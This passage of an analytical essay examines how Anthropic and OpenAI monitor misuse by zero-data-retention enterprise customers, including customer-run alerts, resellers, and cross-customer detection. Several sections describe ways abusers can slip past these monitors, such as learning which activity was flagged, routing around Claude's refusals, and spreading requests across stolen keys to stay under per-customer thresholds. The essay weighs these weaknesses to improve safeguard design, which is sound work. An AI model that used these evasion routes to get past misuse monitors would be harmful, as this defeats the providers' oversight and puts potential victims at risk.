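### When the customer is the abuser

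If the customer itself is behind the misuse, an alert sent only to the customer reveals which activity the monitor noticed, so the abuser can change the method and try again. The developers of the platform behind the chikungunya case already tested their routing against Claude's refusals, and such alerts would have helped them.

In its September announcement, Anthropic did not explain what happens if a customer ignores a flag or caused it. Its main defence is to restrict the programme to eligible customers. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the real-time classifiers and the company's enforcement systems continue to cover customers on the temporary ZDR arrangement, which Anthropic can withdraw after misuse. These measures are probably enough while the customers are mostly well-known banks and insurers, but they will be less reassuring if the programme grows to thousands of firms unfamiliar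 to Anthropic. If a victim's complaint later implicated one of those firms, Anthropic might have to ask that firm for the evidence.

OpenAI's design is better here because a dishonest customer can't keep the signal to itself. But the label "hacking, severe" can apply to both a criminal's work and a penetration tester's, and OpenAI's staff can't read the text to tell them apart. They can cut off the customer without seeing the text or ask it to explain. If they ask, an innocent firm may have to hand over the confidential text it chose zero data retention (ZDR) to protect, and a guilty one can send only a few harmless conversations.

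Safety Retention would let OpenAI examine the evidence itself, but the written notice is a serious weakness against a deliberate abuser. A spy who learns that OpenAI is about to start keeping flagged prompts can stop sending them. The notice makes more sense for a legitimate company with a few bad users, which may need time to tell its clients.

Abuse is harder still to police when it comes through resellers. The biology platform reached Claude through partners with zero data retention (ZDR), so a careless partner can give an abuser the same protection that a bank would get. Anthropic's temporary ZDR arrangement is for internal use, but some products built on Claude may extend it to their own eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

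That responsibility may be difficult to carry out. For example, a start-up that sells a Claude-based research tool to 300 law firms might have promised never to read their documents. If it receives a Safety Case about one of the firms, its staff can't open the transcript without breaking that promise. They could forward the alert to the firm, but if a partner there is the abuser, the warning would again go to the wrong person. The start-up would also lose a customer if it found real misuse, so it has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

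### Patterns across customers

Both companies say their systems look across related activity, but neither makes clear in its announcement whether this includes activity from different customers. The related activity could all belong to one customer, who can have many sessions and accounts.

Suppose the monitor opens a Safety Case when it finds 30 suspicious requests in one customer's window, and a hacker with keys stolen from 12 companies sends ten suspicious requests through each. (These numbers are invented.) None of the companies gets an alert, although the hacker has sent 120 suspicious requests in total. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who rotated stolen keys, worked in much the same way.

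A provider's investigators could search for the rare word or server name that links the 12 accounts if everyone's text were in one place. When the text is in 12 separate clouds, they have to rely on what they still hold, such as network addresses, request times and classifier results. That could be enough to catch a hacker who uses the same server for every key, but probably not one who hides behind a different home internet connection each time.

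The split between cloud companies may make this worse. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. A campaign spread across both services would pass through two separate monitors, and somebody would have to compare the results.

A provider could recover some of this ability without collecting the text. Once it found a distinctive phrase in a confirmed attack, it could have the monitor in every customer's cloud search for the phrase and return only a yes or no. This would resemble matching known abuse images. But it would also let the provider search the private records of hundreds of businesses for any words, so customers would be right to demand strict limits on what it could search for.

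Customer-run review also removes some of the evidence investigators use to improve classifiers. Anthropic improved its detectors by studying GTG-1002 and other banned accounts, but under EFS it does not use customers' conversations to train models or classifiers. Customers' reports may help a little, but a report confirming that a key was stolen and has been cancelled contains much less information than the thief's 3,000 requests.

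### Who reads the alerts

On expertise, Anthropic says that customers' teams are already "trained and cleared". They are certainly cleared to read confidential files, but they may not be able to recognise an AI-run attack or a dangerous virology plan. A big bank's security team could probably recognise the attack. A hospital's security team would need a biologist's help to recognise the virology plan, and the obvious biologist to ask might be a close colleague of the person under suspicion.

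Even a well-trained customer team won't get much practice with real cases. Suppose 1,000 customers each receive 100 Safety Cases a year, and 50 of the 100,000 are real. At half an hour per case, each customer spends only 50 hours a year on reviews, but the average customer sees a real case once in 20 years. One central team doing all the reviews would need about 25 people and would see a real case roughly every week. These figures are made up, but any system that divides rare events among many separate teams will have the same problem.

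Smaller customers may do better to let the provider help review flags. In the September design, customer-owned storage and fully automated review were separate options, so a firm with less sensitive data could in principle keep its own records and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flags.

Anthropic could also test how well customers handle the alerts by sending them an occasional made-up Safety Case, as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. If a third of customers never responded, Anthropic would know that those customers were probably not reading their real alerts either.
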